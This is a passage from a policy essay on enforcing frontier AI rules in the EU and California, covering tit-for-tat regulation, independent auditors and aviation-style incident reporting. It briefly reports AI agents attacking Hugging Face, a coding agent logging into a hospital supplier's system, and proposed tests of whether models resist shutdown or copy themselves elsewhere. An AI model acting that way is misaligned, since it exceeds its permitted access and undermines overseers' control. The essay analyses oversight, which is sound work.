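A developer that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation can be fined for that alone, long before the office considers restricting its model, so the fine doesn't really belong at the top of the series. The series is more credible because the Commission can respond to a small refusal with a small fine. Mondaq also expects that the authorities may sometimes publicise measures against a named developer. Publicity could work as a further step, since the executives Braithwaite interviewed cared about their companies' reputations even when bad press did little damage to profits.

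A graduated series of enforcement steps also reduces the reward for stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss work by Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm can profit from refusing to comply at first, because negotiation delays its costs and may win it concessions. A developer could spend months in friendly talks with the AI Office while continuing to sell the model. If each month of delay brought a stricter step, prolonging the talks would be less attractive. The office would have to set deadlines for informal dialogue as well as formal requests.

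SB 53 gives California very few of these steps, since it provides no warning or order to fix a violation before a lawsuit. A state that wanted to use responsive regulation would need a wider range of mild measures.

### What "increased trust" is worth

The Commission's promise of "increased trust" to companies that follow the Code of Practice is vague. It seems to mean mainly that they will receive fewer requests for information, since companies outside the Code may receive more.

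Even this could make cooperation easier to sustain. If lighter supervision raised the developer's payoff from cooperating from 3 to 4, the required weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. In one of Scholz's examples, letting cooperative firms save 10 percent of their compliance costs lowers the required weight from 0.67 to 0.23. In another, better monitoring of firms that already comply raises the weight to 0.92, because those firms cooperate partly in return for freedom from close supervision. If signatories had to answer as many questions as everyone else, the Commission's promise would be worth little to them.

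The promise doesn't grant legal immunity, and it depends on the company following the Code, so a signature alone shouldn't secure it. A company could presumably lose the Commission's trust by leaving the Code, missing its reporting deadlines or concealing a serious incident.

The right response is less clear when a signatory and the AI Office disagree about the rules, as may have happened with OpenAI's apparent silence about RubyGems. Tit for tat calls for a response to evasion but offers no way to tell it from an honest mistake. Punishing every mistake would give developers less reason to cooperate, while excusing them all would probably lead to more. The AI Office could sensibly start by asking OpenAI for information about the RubyGems incident. OpenAI could keep its trusted status if it answered fully and reported similar incidents in future.

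Regulators that can't observe compliance often rely on weaker signs, such as whether managers seem competent and willing. Scholz expects such regulators to set lower standards as a result and to spend more on checking cooperative firms than they otherwise would. A signature on the Code is also a weak sign, because it requires little of the company until there is something embarrassing to report.

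### Evidence and criticisms

The evidence for responsive regulation is thin relative to its influence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. The model rests partly on Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs. Ayres and Braithwaite call these regulators "benign big guns".

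The study shows that a regulator can have severe powers and still rely on persuasion. It couldn't measure whether these regulators got better compliance than others. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he gave in 1989, Braithwaite accepted that nobody yet knew whether the theory was empirically robust.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had gathered a lot of evidence on parts of responsive regulation but had rarely tested the theory as a whole. One difficulty is deciding what to test. They distinguish a tit-for-tat version from a "restorative justice" version, which places more weight on repairing harm and on the firm's sense of responsibility. A firm might obey because it fears the next enforcement step without coming to accept the rule, so a study that measured only attitudes could miss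 an effect on behaviour, and one that measured only behaviour could miss an effect on attitudes.

Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists more recent work as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 paper by Choi, Chen and colleagues on how companies comply with disclosure rules. Corporate disclosure is closer to AI reporting than nursing homes are, but Braithwaite chose the studies on the list and is a co-author of the theory.

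Australia's competition regulator is an example of how politics can interfere. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen recount how its chairman, Allan Fels, used the media aggressively to promote tough enforcement. Opinion divided sharply between people who wanted a regulator to deter and people who wanted it to cooperate. Parker and Nielsen argue that both camps oversimplified what a regulator should do.

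Christine Parker calls a related problem the "compliance trap". If businesses and politicians don't regard an offence as morally serious, a severe penalty looks unfair and provokes a backlash, while a mild one reinforces the view that the offence is trivial. The AI Office could face this problem with late reports. A large fine for a report filed on day nine instead of day five might look like punishment for bad paperwork, whereas a reminder would suggest that the deadline doesn't matter.

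One solution is to choose the first severe case carefully. Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator can gain a lot from winning a single famous case in which it has political support. For the AI Office, that would mean waiting for a case in which a developer clearly hid something dangerous, but such a case may never occur, or the office may never find out about it.

Baldwin and Black's *Really responsive regulation* (2008) questions how well the theory serves regulators in practice. One concern is that a firm may be responding to several regulators at once, so it can't easily connect its conduct with the treatment it receives. OpenAI, for example, has dealt with both the AI Office and the California Attorney General over the Hugging Face breach.

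Suppose that, in the game, the AI Office treats a candid developer well, but the developer's disclosures lead to a lawsuit in California that lowers its payoff from cooperating from 3 to 2. If a silent developer avoids the lawsuit, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The lawsuit makes cooperating with the AI Office less attractive, even though the office has done nothing wrong.

Regulators could reduce this problem by agreeing on how each may use the others' information. Ayres and Braithwaite also point out that regulators already deal with several parties in a company at once, for example by working with its head office while prosecuting one of its plant managers. But in that case one regulator controls both actions, whereas the AI Office has no control over an American lawsuit.

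Starting with persuasion also means treating a firm's first evasion leniently, which is tolerable for a leaking pipe but much less so if the evasion could contribute to mass deaths. A regulator does not have to start with persuasion in every case, and Ayres and Braithwaite say the best strategy depends on the context. The AI Office could reserve persuasion for late reports and weak documentation, and move straight to required measures when a developer has hidden a loss of control. It should say so in advance, because a developer that expected a conversation and got a market restriction would think the office had broken the bargain.

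### Whether AI meets the conditions

Frontier AI has some of the features that make cooperation likely. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian regulators were more cooperative when they supervised fewer companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms and employed more people from that industry. The AI Office supervises a handful of frontier developers and will deal with them each time they release a model.

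The same features also encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. The usual protections are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and make one regulator responsible for several industries. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that each of these also makes cooperation harder. An official who moves on after a year can't build much trust, and one without discretion can't reward a company for behaving well.

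Political support for leniency can capture an agency without any bribery. In Scholz's pollution example, an agency gains 25 tons of pollution reduction by being strict instead of lenient, whether or not the firm complies. If political support for leniency matters more to the agency than those 25 tons, the agency will be lenient in every case, and the firm will notice and evade every year. Political pressure to be strict also undermines cooperation. An attorney general who expects voters to punish any leniency after a frightening incident will be strict with everyone, so developers will gain nothing by cooperating.

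Another risk of having few firms is that they can act together and offer to cooperate at a lower standard than the regulator would otherwise demand. The regulator may accept to avoid a fight with all of them. Scholz thinks this is most likely when well-organised companies face an isolated regulator that supervises only one industry. Frontier developers already work together in the Frontier Model Forum, though competition between them should make a joint refusal harder to maintain.

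Expertise may be the weakest point. Judging whether a developer's explanation for a failed safeguard is plausible takes expertise, and many of the people who have it have worked for a developer or might want to. Scholz lists well-paid careers in industry among the inducements that can sway officials. A regulator with too few experts will take longer to recognise evasion, which brings back the problem of late discovery. It may also struggle to change its approach as a developer's conduct changes. Baldwin and Black describe a government department that was less able to adjust its inspections because it deployed its staff inflexibly. Outside auditors could help with expertise, provided they were independent.

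Developers may also doubt that the AI Office would ever restrict a leading model, because doing so would also hurt the many European companies that build products on these models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the office would enforce strictly after an evasion, and that otherwise the developer could keep evading indefinitely. The required weight on the future then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the chance is only one in two, no developer that discounts the future at all would cooperate.

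A regulator can bluff for a while. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors who persuaded firms that a court case would be terrible, even though the fines were tiny. But a single company willing to fight in court could have exposed the bluff, and frontier developers have the lawyers to do it. The AI Office would do better to show early that it will use its middle powers, such as evaluations and orders to correct a failure, so that its credibility doesn't depend on a restriction it may never impose.

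Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups a role in enforcement to protect cooperation from capture, so that an outsider can object if a regulator becomes too close to the firms it oversees. For AI, such a group would need to see at least some of what developers tell the AI Office, including incident reports that developers would prefer to keep confidential. Developers might write less candid reports if they knew the group would read them. If the group saw nothing until the office had closed a case, developers could speak more freely, but the group could object only after the office had decided.

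## The case for independent checks on what developers disclose

Cruise's written report on its robotaxi crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company also gave the federal regulator a video that showed it. The AI Office and Cal OES usually have no comparable evidence to check against a developer's account of an incident. If a developer writes that an agent reached the internet once and did no harm, an official can ask more questions, but the answers come from the same company.

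Supporters of independent checks think a developer's disclosures can be incomplete or misleading even if it means well or fears a fine. A well-meaning developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only from Hugging Face. A developer that fears a fine has a reason to file a report, but also to describe the event as mildly as it can legally defend. In both cases, supporters argue, someone outside the company would have to examine the logs to find what was missed or played down.

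Outside checks can also make fines more effective by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose an auditor examines a random fifth of a developer's test runs and passes everything it finds to the state. The auditor has a 20 percent chance of finding a single hidden incident, and an 89 percent chance of finding at least one if the developer has hidden ten. If the developer would lose $10 million by reporting, California's fine deters hiding an incident only when the chance of discovery is at least 91 percent, while a $600 million EU fine does so at 1.6 percent. The audit would therefore do little to make the developer report a single incident in California, but a great deal in Europe.

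### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues outlined a "trust but verify" approach in their 2025 report for Governor Newsom. They wanted third parties to evaluate risks because developers don't always volunteer information about their security, their testing before release or their models' effects after release, as Jackson (2025) explains in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. They also expected companies that faced outside evaluation to improve their safety practices to avoid criticism.

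*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California could put the approach into practice. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their precautions work. The aim is to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

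SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. It gives Cal OES no power to test a model or inspect the logs behind a developer's risk summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but its supporters dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a first step and says California will need more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

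### What a reviewer can see

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a company follows its plan. Such a compliance review doesn't assess the quality of the plan, so a company that promises very little can pass easily. It could still produce evidence of a violation in California, where SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

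The usefulness of the review depends on what the company lets the reviewer see. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, and the earlier example of a coding agent that logged in to a hospital supplier's computer shows how much they differ:

- *Structural* information covers how a company says it governs itself, such as its public framework and organisation chart. It would reveal nothing about the login.
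- *Procedural* information covers how the company puts its policies into practice, and includes internal reports. These might state, wrongly, that the test environment had no internet access.
- *Operational* information includes interviews with staff. An engineer might mention that a colleague had warned about the proxy server a month earlier.
- *Technical* information includes monitoring systems and code. It could show the login itself.

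In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm looks only at structural information, and the company publicly acknowledges that the review took place. That announcement might reassure readers even though the reviewer could not have found the incident. The "comprehensive" review uses all four kinds of information, adds experts in the relevant risks, is repeated every 12 months, and delays some of the company's activities until the company complies in key areas.

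From January 2028, the yearly auditor required by Illinois's SB 315 can compare a large developer's incident reports with its records, if the developer has kept them and the auditor can get them. The auditor can do little to influence an incident while it is happening. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, and an auditor might not have arrived until months later.

An evaluator embedded in the laboratory could learn of an incident much sooner. In the hospital example, it might see the login on the same Thursday as the engineer, before anyone in the company had decided whether the law required a report. This matters most when the definition of an incident depends on judgement, as with California's category for deceptive models, because the evaluator can record what the agent did before the company's lawyers decide what to call it. But an evaluator working on site without access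 to the logs may learn less than an auditor who reads them remotely once a year.

### California's two laws on auditors

Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that regulate the people who do the checking. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, auditors the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending a verifier that misrepresents its work or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

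Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verifier to develop or operate an AI system. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but the law doesn't require it to tell them what it found at any developer.

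A developer might still hire a verifier to protect itself in court. SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. An earlier version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a certifying body had approved its model. The plaintiff would then have had to prove otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, which sponsored the bill in 2025, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, because a developer could have bought legal protection from a body that depended on developers for its business.

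The second law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of these auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer such an audit without registering. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not punish their own employees for whistleblowing.

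AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted rule, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer could write a lenient report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule against conflicts of interest covers the hope of a future job.

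### What California's experts recommended

Newsom sped up both laws on September 18, nine days after signing them, with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order moves the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for AB 1405's registry from January 2029 to December 2027. It also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on four possible changes to state law:

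1. requiring large frontier developers to embed verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test on an ongoing basis;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control.

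The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and proposed stronger rules in answer to all four questions. The state would set minimum standards for developers, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's reporting, these verifiers would assess models continuously, have sufficient access to them, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical competence.

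| Matter | California law now | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Voluntary | Compulsory for large frontier developers |
| Verifier's findings | No duty to send them to the state | Unredacted findings go to state regulators |
| Choice of verifier | The developer hires one if it wishes | The state considers assigning evaluations itself |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours |
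| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Heavy spending on AI research also suffices |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific power | The state can order one immediately |

The change to the definition of a large developer would extend SB 53's penalties to start-ups that spend heavily but have little revenue. The experts would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

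Emergency shutdown also depends on independent findings. The state could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. The developer would remain responsible for containing the problem, and the state would step in if the developer couldn't or wouldn't do so. The developer's own account would be poor evidence, and an official who had to rely on it might order an unnecessary shutdown or accept false reassurance.

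An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the newspaper Al Bayan, developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent bodies would test whether a model could resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers. The experts concede that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable.

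The Legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could begin introducing new bills on December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio. On December 2, *Newsom plans executive order to speed up AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the governor also planned an order to help agencies prepare for the new rules before they pass. Such an order presumably couldn't oblige a developer to admit a verifier.

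The Legislature may change the proposals considerably. *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) is a collection of favourable reactions chosen by Newsom's office. In it, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to move quickly on independent verification and "full incident reporting". Charlie Bullock of LawAI praises the report but points out that it does not settle who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

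### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from industrial pollution. Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the pollution regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

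The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

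The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants most likely to face penalties. More honest audits seem to have reduced pollution partly because a regulator was ready to act on them.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them, so a legislature that wants to adopt only one can't tell which to choose. SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the verifier's conclusions. The ban is sensible but may achieve little by itself, because an auditor who wants next year's contract can guess which findings will please the client, even if this year's fee is fixed.

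#### Access as a form of payment

Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluator METR, described a similar pressure at a California Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. His testimony doesn't show that METR has softened a finding, and the pressure he described is less serious than the systematic false readings in Gujarat. But it suggests that an evaluator can depend on a developer without depending on its fees, because the evaluator can't do its work if it isn't invited back.

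Sometimes evaluators depend on developers financially too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. With less free access, METR might have investigated less thoroughly, so OpenAI could have influenced the result without asking for any change to the text.

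Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove the pressure that comes from fees, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access. To remove that pressure too, the state would have to choose the evaluator and require the developer to let it in. Suppose there are four licensed evaluators and the state draws one at random for each developer every year. Whether an evaluator is strict or lenient, it has a one-in-four chance of returning to the same developer the next year. The developer and the evaluator may still meet often in such a small industry, but the developer can no longer reward a favourable report with another invitation.

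California's experts recommend only that the state consider assigning evaluations. They would also fund a public computing cluster with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. If the state can collect a surcharge on every audit, it could probably collect the whole fee and pay the auditors itself.

Re-checking would be harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. A second auditor of an AI developer could check whether the first had counted the losses of control correctly or missed a login in the records. But two honest experts might disagree about whether a model's behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk, and a bonus for accuracy would then reward whichever expert agreed with the state. It would be better to limit re-checks and bonuses to facts a second person can verify.

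### The costs of letting outsiders in

Few people can judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards work, and they often move between the groups that should check one another. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind the 2025 California report, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. He then helped write the Carnegie study, and responded to the November recommendations as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One of the study's other writers now works at Cal OES, and an adviser on the study now works at OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased, and strict rules against past connections would exclude many of the most qualified people.

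Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist evaluation firm, so that the accountants check documents and procedures while the specialists spend their time on the models. Requiring audits by law would also give more people a reason to become auditors. However, training them takes time, and if California required audits before there were enough competent auditors, it might get many minimalist reports. The state could start with the few largest developers and a short list of checks, such as comparing incident reports with the logs of agents' internet traffic.

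The cost of a review falls more heavily on small companies. Homewood and colleagues note that some expenses, including managers' and lawyers' time, don't shrink with the scope of the review. Limiting compulsory audits to large developers addresses this fairly well, especially if size is measured by AI spending as well as revenue, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can presumably afford an auditor.

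Security is a stronger reason for caution, because a reviewer who can see how a developer protects its model weights also learns how someone might steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In their best-known example, a person found a weakness in cloud security during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One.

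The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many outside firms had access during those 20 years. A review can also reveal a weakness before an attacker finds it. Banks and cloud providers routinely let outsiders examine their security. An AI developer could take the same precautions by recording every file a reviewer opens, giving each reviewer only the access the task needs, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. But the developer shouldn't have the final say on which precautions are necessary, because it could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing records. Jackson reports that METR had to work with what it called "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation.

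Sending unredacted findings to the state creates another copy that could be stolen. A verifier could reduce this risk by describing a vulnerability without explaining how to exploit it, and by letting officials read the most sensitive details at the laboratory.

Employees may also withhold information from an interviewer who they know reports to the state. An engineer might leave out a colleague's mistake, and her manager might advise her to. But Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. An employee is probably more candid if she expects the reviewer to protect her and thinks that speaking up will improve something. A verifier could keep interviewees' names out of its findings, though this would help less in a small team.

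Logs can partly substitute for candid employees. Computers record an agent's internet traffic automatically, so an engineer can't make that record vaguer with careful wording. But the logs won't show why a manager postponed a repair, and staff who expect auditors to read their messages may discuss such decisions only in person.

The drawback that is hardest to avoid is the loss of informal candour between developers and evaluators. A developer that invites an evaluator in voluntarily may show the evaluator a strange result long before anyone understands it, because the evaluator can help explain it. If every finding goes to the state unredacted, a half-understood result could end up in a lawsuit, so the developer may give verifiers only what the law requires. California's suit already uses OpenAI's disclosures against the company.

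Supporters can reply that a developer can end friendly access whenever it wants, and may limit it most when something has gone badly wrong. They can also try to preserve some informal discussion. The law could require a verifier to send the state its final findings and any sign of imminent danger, but give the developer two weeks to explain other preliminary results before they go into the file. Some evaluators could continue to work by invitation, with no duty to report to an enforcement authority.

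If a developer can choose who sees an awkward result first, it will probably choose a friendly evaluator it invited over the state's verifier. The verifier would then need access to the same logs as the invited evaluator, so that the developer couldn't hide the result from the state.

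## Whether voluntary incident reporting survives a legal duty to report

Once the law requires developers to report some incidents, they may stop volunteering others, an effect economists would call crowding out. They might worry, for instance, that a voluntary report would lead the regulator to ask why they hadn't filed a compulsory one. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar concern, that broad mandates could discourage early warnings.

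The other possibility is that the duty covers a few grave events and a voluntary channel collects the near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, in which Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare nine American industries, finds that mandates generally apply to severe harm. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm, so a duty limited to major harm would leave nearly all of those reports to a voluntary channel.

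### American aviation

An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, immediately after an accident and file a written report within ten days. An event counts as an accident if somebody dies or is seriously hurt, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. A few lesser events, such as a fire in flight, also require immediate notice. The NTSB can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, and Wei and Heim think this has made the industry more willing to work with it.

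The voluntary channel grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

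The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed the work to the space agency NASA a year later. The FAA's stated reason, quoted in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, was that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

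1. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
2. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
3. NASA removes all identifying information and returns the top strip of the form to the reporter as proof of filing.
4. NASA destroys the original. If it has selected the report for full analysis, a version without names goes into a public database.

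The strip matters if the FAA learns of the same event another way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

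The waiver is narrow. A finding of violation still counts against the pilot, so a pilot who has used the waiver to avoid a suspension can't use it again for five years. It also doesn't cover events that the law requires operators to report. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the database, NASA forwards reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. A pilot therefore can't avoid compulsory reporting by filing a voluntary report.

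Airlines also run their own voluntary programmes. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an employee reports to a committee with one member from the airline, one from the regulator (the FAA) and usually one from the employees' union. The committee decides by consensus what to do, for example whether a pilot needs retraining. If it accepts the report, the employee generally escapes punishment, though not for crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. So people will volunteer information to a committee that includes the regulator, provided they know beforehand what the regulator will do with it.

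Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that some carriers and staff don't take part in the FAA's voluntary programmes. FAA specialists thought the participants were a good enough sample of the whole industry, but the auditors disagreed.

The American schemes can't show what a new duty does to existing voluntary reports, because the accident rules are older than the ASRS. In Britain, too, the legal duty came first. Paylor (2007) describes compulsory reports to the Civil Aviation Authority as the top layer of a British system that had developed over 30 years. The confidential voluntary scheme, CHIRP (2026), followed in 1982, modelled on the ASRS, and was still publishing its newsletter in June 2026. A voluntary scheme can evidently start and last for decades alongside a legal duty, but neither country's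 experience shows whether people would have volunteered more reports without the duty.

### What the number of reports can't show

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. In April 2026, NASA wrote that the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February, and NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 9,881 for April. About half of the April reports came from airline and air taxi pilots. The ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

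More people now know about the scheme, they can file online, and airlines forward reports from their own programmes to NASA, so the 20-fold rise in yearly reports since 1976 doesn't mean flying has become 20 times more dangerous. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back near its earlier level by 2023.

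Several people may also report the same event. In 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation recorded 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in its members' programmes, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Most accounts also go unchecked. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. It advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends or distributions and recommends using them to find hazards that need further study.

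A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Monthly reports in the charter programmes fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests this may reflect seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation.

### Denmark's compulsory reports without punishment

Denmark is the most useful case because it changed its rules twice within a few years. In the 1990s, pilots reported safety problems voluntarily. In 1997, the freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in their reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped sending the authority supplementary information. Christensen (2007), who worked for the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

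Another problem was that controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they expected to be punished if they were partly to blame. Regulators, professional organisations and the air traffic service explained this to a parliamentary committee, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

The new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article based on an account by the head of incident investigation at the air traffic service, describes its terms. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report listed kinds of events, and anyone who doesn't can be fined. A person who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity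 is an offence. An employer can still retrain someone or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

The law also lets a controller whose mistake is reported by a pilot keep immunity only if the controller reports it too. When two people see an event, each therefore has a reason to report it promptly in case the other does, and neither loses anything by reporting.

The number of reports rose. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation body, gives an increase of more than 75 percent in reports on flight operations. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, in a country with about 6,000 licence holders. Roughly a quarter were air traffic reports, many about kinds of events that had previously gone unreported. Reporting stayed near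 that level, averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

This increase may have been mainly a recovery of reports that the loss of confidentiality had discouraged, at least for flight operations. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the new law, a 75 percent rise would have brought them back to only 88 percent of that level. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not count the same things and the Danish sources don't give the numbers for 1999 and 2000.

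#### Compulsion and punishment

A legislature can make incident reporting compulsory without punishing the mistakes reported, as Denmark has done in aviation. Danish air traffic controllers can be fined for failing to report, but they face no penalty for honest mistakes they report. AI developers in California can also be fined for failing to report, but they have no protection if a report reveals another violation.

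| | Reporter has protection | Reporter has little or no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Report is voluntary | ASRS | Denmark from 1997 to 2001 |
| Report is compulsory | Denmark from 2001 | California's SB 53 |

Denmark introduced mandatory reporting, confidentiality and immunity together in August 2001, so the Danish figures can't show how much each change contributed. They are evidence against a strong version of the crowding-out argument, which holds that compulsion itself makes people disclose less. If it did, confidentiality and immunity must have more than offset the effect.

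The falls in reporting are more informative than the rise, because much less changed at once in each case. Denmark's count halved after reports lost their confidentiality, though reporting was still voluntary. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident, in which a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop because they saw another jet being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Controllers' reports fell by 50 percent, according to the aviation journalist Moxon, so far more people than the three who stood trial must have stopped reporting.

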